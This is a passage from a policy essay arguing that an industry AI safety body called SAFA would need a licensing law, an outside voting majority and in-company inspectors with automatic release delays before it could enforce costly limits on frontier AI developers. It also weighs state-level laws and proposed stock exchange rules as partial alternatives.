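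The two sides disagree most about whether a private body makes a law more or less likely. Supporters see SAFA as a first draft for Congress. Critics expect it to give politicians a reason to do nothing, which is close to what Héritier and Eckert found in the paper and plastics industries. The early signs favour the critics. Within a week of the SAFA report, the White House accepted a voluntary commitment, and Duball concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation. But the White House opposed federal legislation long before the companies planned SAFA, so the plan can't be the only cause.

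### The smallest changes that would make a costly limit credible

SAFA could keep its name, its staff and much of its plan. Three changes would turn it into a body that could hold its members to a limit they disliked, and each needs the other two:

1. **A licence with a default rule.** A law would forbid developers to sell a frontier model, or to use one for research on more capable models, without a licence from a public regulator. If SAFA had not proposed an adequate limit by a fixed date, the regulator's own rule would take effect. This would cover Meta and foreign developers that sell in the United States, and it would make failure to agree costly.
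2. **An outside majority.** A public authority would appoint most of the voting members, and none of them could depend on a developer for income. A separate panel, which the industry neither appointed nor paid directly, would define dangerous capabilities and estimate the risk. Developers could still advise, write tests and hold a minority of the votes.
3. **Inspectors inside the companies, and automatic penalties.** Inspectors would have a standing right to read logs and interview staff while developers trained and tested their models. A proven breach would delay the developer's next release by a period fixed in advance, unless the regulator published a reason to shorten it.

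Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by skipping a 60-day wait, but a proven breach would delay its next model by six months and cost it $3 billion. If inspectors prove half of all breaches and the regulator imposes the delay in four out of five of those cases, the expected penalty is $1.2 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the limit binds.

Without the licence, a developer could resign from SAFA to escape the inspectors. Without the outside majority, the developers could set a limit too weak to constrain them. Without the inspectors, the regulator could enforce the licence only against what a developer does in public. The changes leave out some useful measures, such as protection for staff who report problems, because states already provide part of them. They also leave out the slowdown that Hassabis wanted, since a regulator that can withhold licences could order one.

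The first change needs a legislature, and Congress seems unlikely to act soon. California or New York could start with a licence for models sold within the state, though developers might challenge the law in court. A single state would find it harder to regulate research that a developer does elsewhere.

Stock exchanges offer another partial route. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) carries a 1 December announcement that the exchange has asked the SEC to consider standards that would require companies to undergo an annual independent examination and report publicly on their AI risk policies and safeguards. An exchange can enforce SEC-approved rules against its listed companies, which is more than SAFA could do. But a company can list on another exchange, and the proposed rules would require it to describe its safeguards but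 would not set a limit on risk.
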